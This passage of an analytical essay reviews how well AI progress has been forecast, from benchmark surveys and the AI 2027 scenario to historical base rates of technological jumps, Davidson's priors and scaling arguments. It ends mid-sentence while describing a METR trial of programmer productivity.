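By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several such surprises. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, then asked its readers to predict results for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the 421 participants' answers. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
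|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result 81 percent of the time on average across the five tests, which is almost perfect calibration. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

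On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents neglected the existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because they might suggest dangerous hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88 percent was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but OpenAI's audit in February 2026 later found faulty checks in at least 16 percent of the set. A model without prior knowledge of the fixes may have been unable to reach 88 percent.

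The respondents were furthest off on money. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to have annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion:

forecast growth: 16 / 4.7 ≈ 3.4 times  
actual growth: 30.4 / 6.4 ≈ 4.8 times  
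forecast growth from the right starting figure: 3.4 × 6.4 ≈ $22 billion

About half of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from the wrong starting figure, and the rest came from faster growth than expected. Only 58 percent of the respondents' 80 percent ranges for revenue contained the actual result.

But the forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

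Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical usefulness.

Her forecasts for 2026 were too cautious again. In January she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by December, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published in March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. She had also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by December, and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts in mid-August:

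- Models had already finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, both from the easier list.
- She thought that AI had met one of the harder predictions, a publishable mathematics paper, in spirit, although people doubted that AI could write the paper as well as find the proof.
- She found no documented case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

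She estimates that models were reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. She used two AI models to help with the scoring.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, provided the best-known example in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images and got the timing wrong. Test scores for reading scans don't measure the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes examining patients, advising other doctors and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

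*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes many more checkable predictions. It describes how AI could progress from coding assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Not all of its writers expected this to happen on schedule. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall pace matched the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

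AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own predictions with what happened. It divides the actual pace of each measure by the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and the overall result is about 65 percent. At that pace, an event due after 12 months takes about 18. The best SWE-bench Verified score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario, but its revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

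The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders combined the measures. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, the graders averaged the categories instead of the individual predictions. A simple average of the predictions gives 75 percent, and their median gives 84 percent. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, another grader had judged in autumn 2025 that progress was only about a month behind the scenario.

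In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The update dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. The forecasters consider their prediction about public concern over AI their biggest error. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that.

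Their view changed again after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted it would five months later. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He suspects many people are correcting for not having taken the developers' own statements seriously earlier.

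These forecasters have changed direction twice in two years. Their expected dates moved later during 2025, when many analysts came to think the gains from reasoning models would not last. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, was that over two-thirds of those models' improvement came from longer thinking, which developers could not keep extending without many more chips. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but with swings this large, the date published in any one quarter deserves little weight.

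Metaculus forecasts moved in different directions between October 2025 and July 2026. The estimated date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, so it stayed about two years away, while the date for the harder question moved eight months earlier. The later date need not mean that forecasters thought progress had slowed, because it also depends on when somebody runs the tests that the question requires.

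Several other predictions of fast progress have not yet reached their deadlines. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6 percent chance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* rated three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall behind.

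### Expert surveys of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI can't yet be checked against outcomes, so we can only examine how they differ and how they have changed. The dates below are median forecasts of when the chance of human-level AI reaches 50 percent. The first five rows use AI Impacts' definition, which requires that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

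| Survey | Respondents | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (published 2026) | AI researchers | 2042 |
| AI Digest, around the start of 2025 | Readers of AI Digest | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI experts | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047 |

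The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both rows apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. This milestone looks easier than AI Impacts' milestone, which includes physical work, yet the institute's experts gave a later date.

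Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on who is asked. AI Digest's readers and the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey answered at about the same time, using the same definition, and their median dates are 12 years apart. The readers had chosen to take part in a survey by a site about fast AI progress. Their accuracy on the 2025 benchmark questions does not show whose date is better, because readers who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

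The researchers' median date hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 18 years closer in about two and a half years. They evidently had not expected the language models of 2022 and 2023. Extrapolating that shift would give an even earlier date in the next survey, but the researchers could do the same and correct their forecasts today.

### Low on benchmarks, high on practical effects?

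There is evidence for the common view that Cotra mentions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions from a contest that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. For each question, Prieto took the probability that the crowd had given to slower progress than actually occurred. These probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts were unbiased, and cluster near 1 if progress was faster than the crowd expected.

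Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions. When he separated them by subject, he found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its economic forecasts, such as those of technology companies' market value, were slightly high, but that could be due to chance. Prieto doubts that all these measures are very informative about AI's practical effects. The computing questions, for example, covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

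Later forecasts do not fit the pattern as well.

| Forecasts | Benchmark scores | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, for 2022 | Too low on MATH and MMLU | Not scored |
| Metaculus contest, to 2023 | Too low | Computing power and paper counts too high |
| 2022 tournament | Too low | Cost of training too low |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Mixed | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
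| Cotra, for 2025 | Mostly too high | Revenue too low, public concern somewhat too high |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Too high on SWE-bench | Revenue slightly too low, valuation and help with research too high |

Forecasters consistently underestimated benchmark scores until about 2022. By 2025, some forecasts were too high and others too low, at least among people who follow AI closely. Forecasts of practical effects were also wrong in both directions. Developers earned more money than people expected, while the public, governments and professions changed more slowly than expected.

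Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", shows a similar split. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, but the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. The post is by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, who is not a neutral judge of his record.

Some newer evidence supports the view that forecasts overstate usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than forecast, and that at an 80 percent success rate the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. These data may understate what the models could do, since they depend partly on which tasks employees hand over,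 but they come from actual work rather than from benchmarks that imitate it.

Memorable failures make the record look worse than it is. People repeat Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was so wrong, but nobody keeps a list of dull predictions that came true. Forecasting contests avoid this problem by fixing the questions in advance. Scenarios graded by their own writers avoid only part of it, because the writers decide afterwards which measures count.

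The evidence also contains fewer separate tests than questions. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score rose from 2 to 24 percent on FrontierMath and from 55 to 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who did not foresee that one model would have been wrong on both benchmarks.

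## How often technological trends break

In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend did about as well as the median human forecast. This method fails when a trend jumps, stalls or settles into a new rate of growth. Language models have a short history, so forecasters also look at how often trends have broken in other technologies, some with records going back centuries.

### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

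AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching images for graphs with abrupt changes. They set many aside because they couldn't find enough historical data. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers the 38 trends they examined, including ship size, bridge spans, chess programs and deaths from syphilis.

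They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has risen by 200 in 5 years, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the size of the jump is 95 years. Where a trend had been growing by a steady percentage, the researchers compared the new value with exponential growth instead. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

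| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. The events include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. The nuclear bomb is the most extreme modern case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and in 1945 nuclear bombs raised that to about 4,500 times.

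On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large robust jump, or 1 percent per decade. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because its researchers chose trends they suspected of jumping. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 cases. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the discussion there supposes, the share would be 8 percent, compared with AI Impacts' 32 percent.

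Some jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aircraft. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes gradually gained speed and range, and the first to fly the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. All-or-nothing scoring can turn steady improvement in language models into similar jumps.

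The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers expect the trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That was a jump of about 400 years of progress if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if it was following a hyperbola, which fitted the earlier warships better.

### Changes in the rate of growth

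AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in either of the two AI trends it examined. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered only two years.

By this standard, the speed-up of 2024 would not count as a jump either. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ten-year jump would be 80 points, and the whole rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 Astra was 48. Scores on a single test can jump much further, as they did on MATH when Minerva raised the best score from about 7 to 50 percent. AI Impacts found a similar difference in its own data, where trends in one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps on average, while all other trends had 0.7.

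A lasting change in the growth rate more closely matches what happened in 2024, and such changes were common. Grace counts relatively sharp ones in 15 of the 38 trends. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, then by 5.7 degrees a year. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

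In 14 of those 15 trends, at least one change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Her inference gives some support to forecasters who extend the trend since 2024 and ignore the slower years before it.

But other bursts of progress soon ended. The Egyptians went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to a 146.5-metre pyramid in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The hyperbola for ships predicted unlimited size in the late 1860s, but by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

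### Progress in other algorithms

Algorithms are a closer comparison for language models than pyramids or ships. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if, in the worst case, its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

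The value of such an improvement depends on the size of the problem. Bubble sort needs about n² steps to sort n items, and merge sort needs about n × log₂ n. Leaving out constant factors, the saving is:

1,000 items: 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 times fewer steps  
1,000,000 items: 10¹² / (2 × 10⁷) = 50,000 times fewer steps

The share of algorithm families that improved faster than computer hardware was 18 percent for problems of size 1,000, 30 percent for size one million and 43 percent for size one billion. Just under half of the families hardly improved, even on large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar dependence on scale when they compared Transformers with LSTMs.

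Hardware improved fairly smoothly, but algorithms improved in rare, large steps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Researchers improved 34 percent of known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms may already have reached their theoretical limit, and in other families researchers may have used up the easy ideas.

Case studies of single problems can therefore mislead. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson point out that the council's data came only from linear solvers, the software used for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a list of constraints. The 50-fold speed-up in mixed-integer optimisation, a harder relative of linear programming, also covers only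 one kind of problem.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) cites an OpenAI analysis of image recognition after AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2019, better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance on ImageNet, a standard test, by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

| Problem | Gain from better methods per year |
|---|---|
| Median algorithm family, problem size 1,000 | 6% |
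| Median algorithm family, size one million | 15% |
| Median algorithm family, size one billion | 28% |
| Mixed-integer optimisation, about 2001–2020 | 22% |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 72% |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 180% |

The figure for language models is very uncertain, but even a much lower one would mean fast progress by these standards. The survey covers only algorithms that give exact answers to precisely defined problems, which excludes neural network training. Its warning about small samples still applies, because language modelling is one problem, and people study its progress partly because it has been unusually fast.

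### Davidson's estimate for general AI

Davidson asked what someone should have believed in 2021 about the arrival of general AI if they knew only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had succeeded. He defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats the research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the estimated chance for the next trial is

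1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance that the first trial seemed to have before anyone tried. The number v, which Davidson calls virtual successes, sets how quickly failures lower the estimate, and a larger v means a slower fall. With v = 1, his usual choice, the chance of success within the next k trials works out as

k / (N + n + k − 1)

The best-known special case is Laplace's rule of succession, which sets N = 2. If each year since 1956 is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of success by 2036 is 16/81, or 20 percent. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten years. Davidson rejects it for this reason and uses four groups of past cases to choose a lower first-year chance:

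- Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build suggest between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he adjusts for the missing failures.
- Other transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 suggest less than 1 in 100. A higher figure, applied to all of them, would predict an implausible number of successes.
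- Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest less than 1 in 130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures suggest about 1 in 170.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1 in 300. The chance of general AI by 2036 is then 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

The starting date matters little when the first-year chance is this low. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the result from 4.2 percent to 4.8 percent. The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent increase in total research effort as a trial, and each 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run. If that compute grows fivefold a year, it alone adds about 160 trials annually. He lowers the chance per trial to allow for this, but fast growth still raises the result.

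| What counts as a trial | Low (%) | Central (%) | High (%) | High, starting in 2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.5 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 1% more research effort | 2 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| 1% more compute | 2 | 15 | 22 | 28 |

Davidson's central estimate gives each definition equal initial weight and assigns a 10 percent probability to general AI being impossible. The resulting probability of general AI is 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 are 1 and 18 percent. If general AI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent.

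Compute has grown faster than he assumed. In his central case, the largest training run in 2036 costs $1 billion and each dollar buys 100 times as much compute as in 2020, for a total of about 22,000 times GPT-3's compute. By July 2025, Grok 4 had already used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, about three quarters of the way to that total on a logarithmic scale. An updated version would include more failed trials so far and probably many more future trials before 2036.

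### Objections to the method

A research project's chance of success changes from year to year. If general AI requires ten inventions in sequence, success in the first decade is almost impossible. Davidson simulated sequential projects and found that, after about 50 years, their chance of success in the next year was within a factor of two of his simple model's. The number of remaining steps is unknown in the simulation, so the next step could always be the last. He accepts that other sequential models might differ more from the simple one.

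A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the method, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's choice of 1956 as the starting date is open to this criticism, but his results change little with other dates. The objection is stronger against his assumed chance of success in the first year. Only loose analogies support any particular value, and raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the result for 2036 from 1.5 to 8.9 percent.

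Another comment, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argues for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in AI forecasts grows exponentially until general AI arrives, most of them will live shortly before it arrives, so anyone interested now is probably close to that date. This argument assumes that general AI will arrive and that we can treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who ever takes an interest. Interest would also grow during a wave of enthusiasm that did not produce general AI.

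The method also leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to the goal. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from general. The omitted evidence now includes five more years of progress, so the figures could instead be too low. He says the method is of little use when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come towards a goal. Researchers measure language models in many ways, but nobody knows what score on any of these measures would amount to a general system.

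Davidson also warns against the popular shortcut of assuming that a steady trend that has lasted Y years will last about another Y. Someone who applied this rule to a month-old building would expect it to stand for only about one more month. The rule leaves out what we know about similar things, and he thinks it usually underestimates how long something will last.

### An illustrative rate for language models

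Language models' own history gives a much higher rate of breaks than AI Impacts' trends. This illustrative calculation, which does not come from a published study, counts two breaks in the past ten years, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. It assumes that breaks occur at random with a constant average rate, so the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution.

Two events are not enough to determine the rate, so the calculation averages over many possible rates. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√rate. After k breaks in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

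1 − [T / (T + t)]^(k + 0.5)

With k = 2, T = 10 and t = 5, this is 1 − (10/15)^2.5, or 64 percent.

| Breaks counted in ten years | One way to get that count | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only ten-year jumps on a broad measure count | 18% |
| 1 | Only the speed-up of 2024 counts | 46% |
| 2 | The Transformer and reasoning models | 64% |
| 4 | Those two, large-scale pretraining and training on human preferences | 84% |

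The estimated frequency of breaks depends on which changes are counted as breaks, and each row is defensible. For example, estimates of how much compute the Transformer saves vary widely, and people can disagree about whether training on human preferences was a break of the same kind.

The rate also depends on the period chosen. Ten years is a convenient window, but it begins just before the Transformer, which inflates the rate. If the period starts in 2012 and still contains two breaks, the chance falls to 53 percent. The list also contains only improvements, because people remember inventions and give them dates, while a slowdown like the one on Penn Treebank after 2017 has no obvious date.

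Neither of the two breaks counted here produced a general system, and a future break might not either. If, for illustration, one break in ten did, the chance of such a break within five years would be 1 − (10/10.5)^2.5, or about 11 percent. If half did, it would be 43 percent. The history of language models gives no basis for choosing between these fractions. A general system could also arrive without another break if the present trend continued for long enough.

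### Which past cases resemble language models

AI Impacts' rate implies about a 0.5 percent chance of a large robust jump in five years, while the count of two breaks implies a 64 percent chance of some kind of break. Most of the difference comes from the definitions, since AI Impacts required a century of progress at once and the other count required only an important new method.

They could also disagree about which cases to include. Of Davidson's four groups, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building general AI. The technologies most like general AI in their effects are too few to give a reliable rate. He therefore uses several groups and weights them by judgement. He suggests testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether it gives sensible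 probabilities in other fields.

The same case can support opposite conclusions about whether progress was sudden, depending on what is measured. In the discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter says that people are wrong to attribute the suddenness of nuclear weapons to physics alone, since engineers first had to scale up uranium and plutonium production. Another objects to looking for historical patterns by choosing whichever period and measure fit a story. The work before 1945 might look gradual on a chart of uranium production, but the bomb is a sudden jump on a chart of explosive power.

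For forecasts of the next few years, changes in growth rate are probably the most useful comparison, because one occurred in 2024. Grace found them in 15 of 38 trends, so they are common, but her trends cover periods from a few years to several thousand, and she gives no yearly rate. She also chose trends that were likely to contain jumps, and judged changes in growth rate at a glance. A random sample of technologies, with a fixed rule for what counts as a change, would give a much better base rate.

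## From measured trends to general systems

Base rates describe how often trends break, but not where a trend leads if it holds. People who expect language models to become general systems therefore need a further argument. It has four premises:

1. The measures of progress track real ability.
2. The inputs that drive progress keep growing.
3. Ability on tested work carries over to work that nobody has tested.
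4. Current methods lack no ability that general work requires.

If all four conditions hold for long enough, systems trained by roughly today's methods will eventually do most intellectual work. The measures have held up fairly well on hidden questions, and compute will probably grow quickly for another year or two. It is harder to test whether ability carries over or whether something essential is missing, because a weakness may not show until someone uses the system for a real job. The conclusion could still be true if current methods lack something essential, for example if AI systems helped researchers invent it.

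### The argument from scale

The best-known early argument that scaling could produce general systems is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the independent writer Gwern Branwen published soon after GPT-3 came out. It argues that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at very large scale. On this view, a big enough network acquires reasoning in training, so researchers do not have to design it in.

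Branwen's explanation starts from the fact that networks take shortcuts, such as lowering their loss by memorising the sums in their training text. But web text contains far too many different sums to memorise, so eventually a procedure that adds numbers predicts better and takes up less room than a growing list of answers. He thought the same pressure gave GPT-3 its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

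GPT-3 surprised even him, because he had thought the scaling curves were starting to bend and that models beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He also noted that no one would have predicted what it could write from its scores on Penn Treebank and LAMBADA. This supports his view that models gain abilities nobody tested for as their loss falls, but it also means those abilities are hard to forecast. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

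A post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, set out the same argument in numbered steps to dispute it. The post predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6 percent on research-level mathematics contradicts that forecast. The post could still be right about size alone, since reasoning models were also trained on problems with checkable answers. Branwen had expected models like GPT-3 to be one component of later systems.

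Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* put dates on the argument by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that training compute and the efficiency of methods were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together gives

10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times more effective compute each year

He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a bright high-school student. He expected roughly another 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2027, and with it a jump of similar size, to systems that could do the work of an AI researcher.

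Aschenbrenner's figure for methods is close to Ho and colleagues' uncertain estimate of a 2.8-fold improvement a year. His comparison with school ages is weaker. GPT-4 did well on exams that most students would fail, but it was bad at things children do easily, such as learning a new game by playing it. A model that is far ahead of people in some skills and far behind in others has no school age, so nobody can mark the point on the chart where the line reaches "AI researcher". Aschenbrenner could reply that each generation improves at nearly everything, so the weakest skill will eventually reach the human level too, but that works only if the weakest skills are improving.

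Dario Amodei's position in 2026 relies less on today's methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, AI might help researchers develop an ability that current models lack. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, which gives him some support. But looking for a missing ability is not a well-specified task, and it may be the part of research where AI helps least.

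### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against measuring intelligence by skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can produce skill at almost any fixed task, so a high score may reflect the training more than the system. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two students with the same prior knowledge both score 90 percent in a new subject, one after ten exercises and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

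Chollet built ARC so that memorised answers would not help, and language models did badly on it for years. Many people concluded that such models could not reason about unfamiliar problems. The score of 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 has made that conclusion outdated. It does not refute Chollet's definition of intelligence, because we cannot tell from the score how many similar puzzles the developer used in training.

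Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to amounts of text. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens and estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as much text, and perhaps a million times as much.

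The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody learns law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages from 200 million words. Patel's better evidence is how models learn new skills after pretraining. A pretrained model has read more than any person, but developers still hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

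One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store anything like a leading model's parameters, which take up terabytes. Evolution more likely found good rules for learning. Another objection is that people also learn from sight, touch and sound, which would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of that input and are just as intelligent.

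A more technical objection is that larger models need less data, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with Patel's estimate of five trillion parameters for a leading model. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how much size could help. For Chinchilla itself, the limited number of parameters adds 0.0815 to the loss and the limited text adds 0.0752. An infinitely large model would lose nothing from its size, so its text term could rise to 0.1567 with the same total loss. It would need less text by a factor of

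(0.1567 / 0.0752)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4

Patel gets a factor of about 10. Either figure is tiny next to 50,000. The formula covers only one way of training on one kind of text, so it can't rule out a more efficient learning method. But it suggests that bigger versions of the current method will not close the gap.

Forethought accepts that models learn inefficiently and expects that they still will when AI first matches human researchers in overall output. It argues that AI could then fix the problem. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. An efficient algorithm that AI systems developed inside a data centre would therefore probably work on other tasks too.

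This assumes that AI can do very good research before it can learn efficiently. Forethought expects some difficulty here. Current models work well with the Transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. No such material would exist for a method that an AI system had just invented, so the next models might work less well with it than with the method it replaced. AI systems could write the missing examples themselves, but this would take time and computing power. Forethought concludes that the problem would slow progress but not stop it, which is plausible but untested.

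Patel thinks models can be useful even if they learn inefficiently. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of uses, so they can teach models common office tasks very wastefully and still make money. He expects jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems to last longer, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

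People also keep what they learn on the job, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed in use. In an earlier essay, Patel described writing a text with a model whose suggestions became useful only after several paragraphs. thezvi replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel had put little work into his tools compared with what is possible. Software that preserves a model's earlier reasoning improved results on ARC-AGI-3, which supports this reply within a single task. It is much less clear that stored notes can replace what an employee learns in a year.

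### Programmers with and without AI

A controlled trial with people doing their normal work directly tests whether ability carries over. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and nearly every task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

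The trial measured

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

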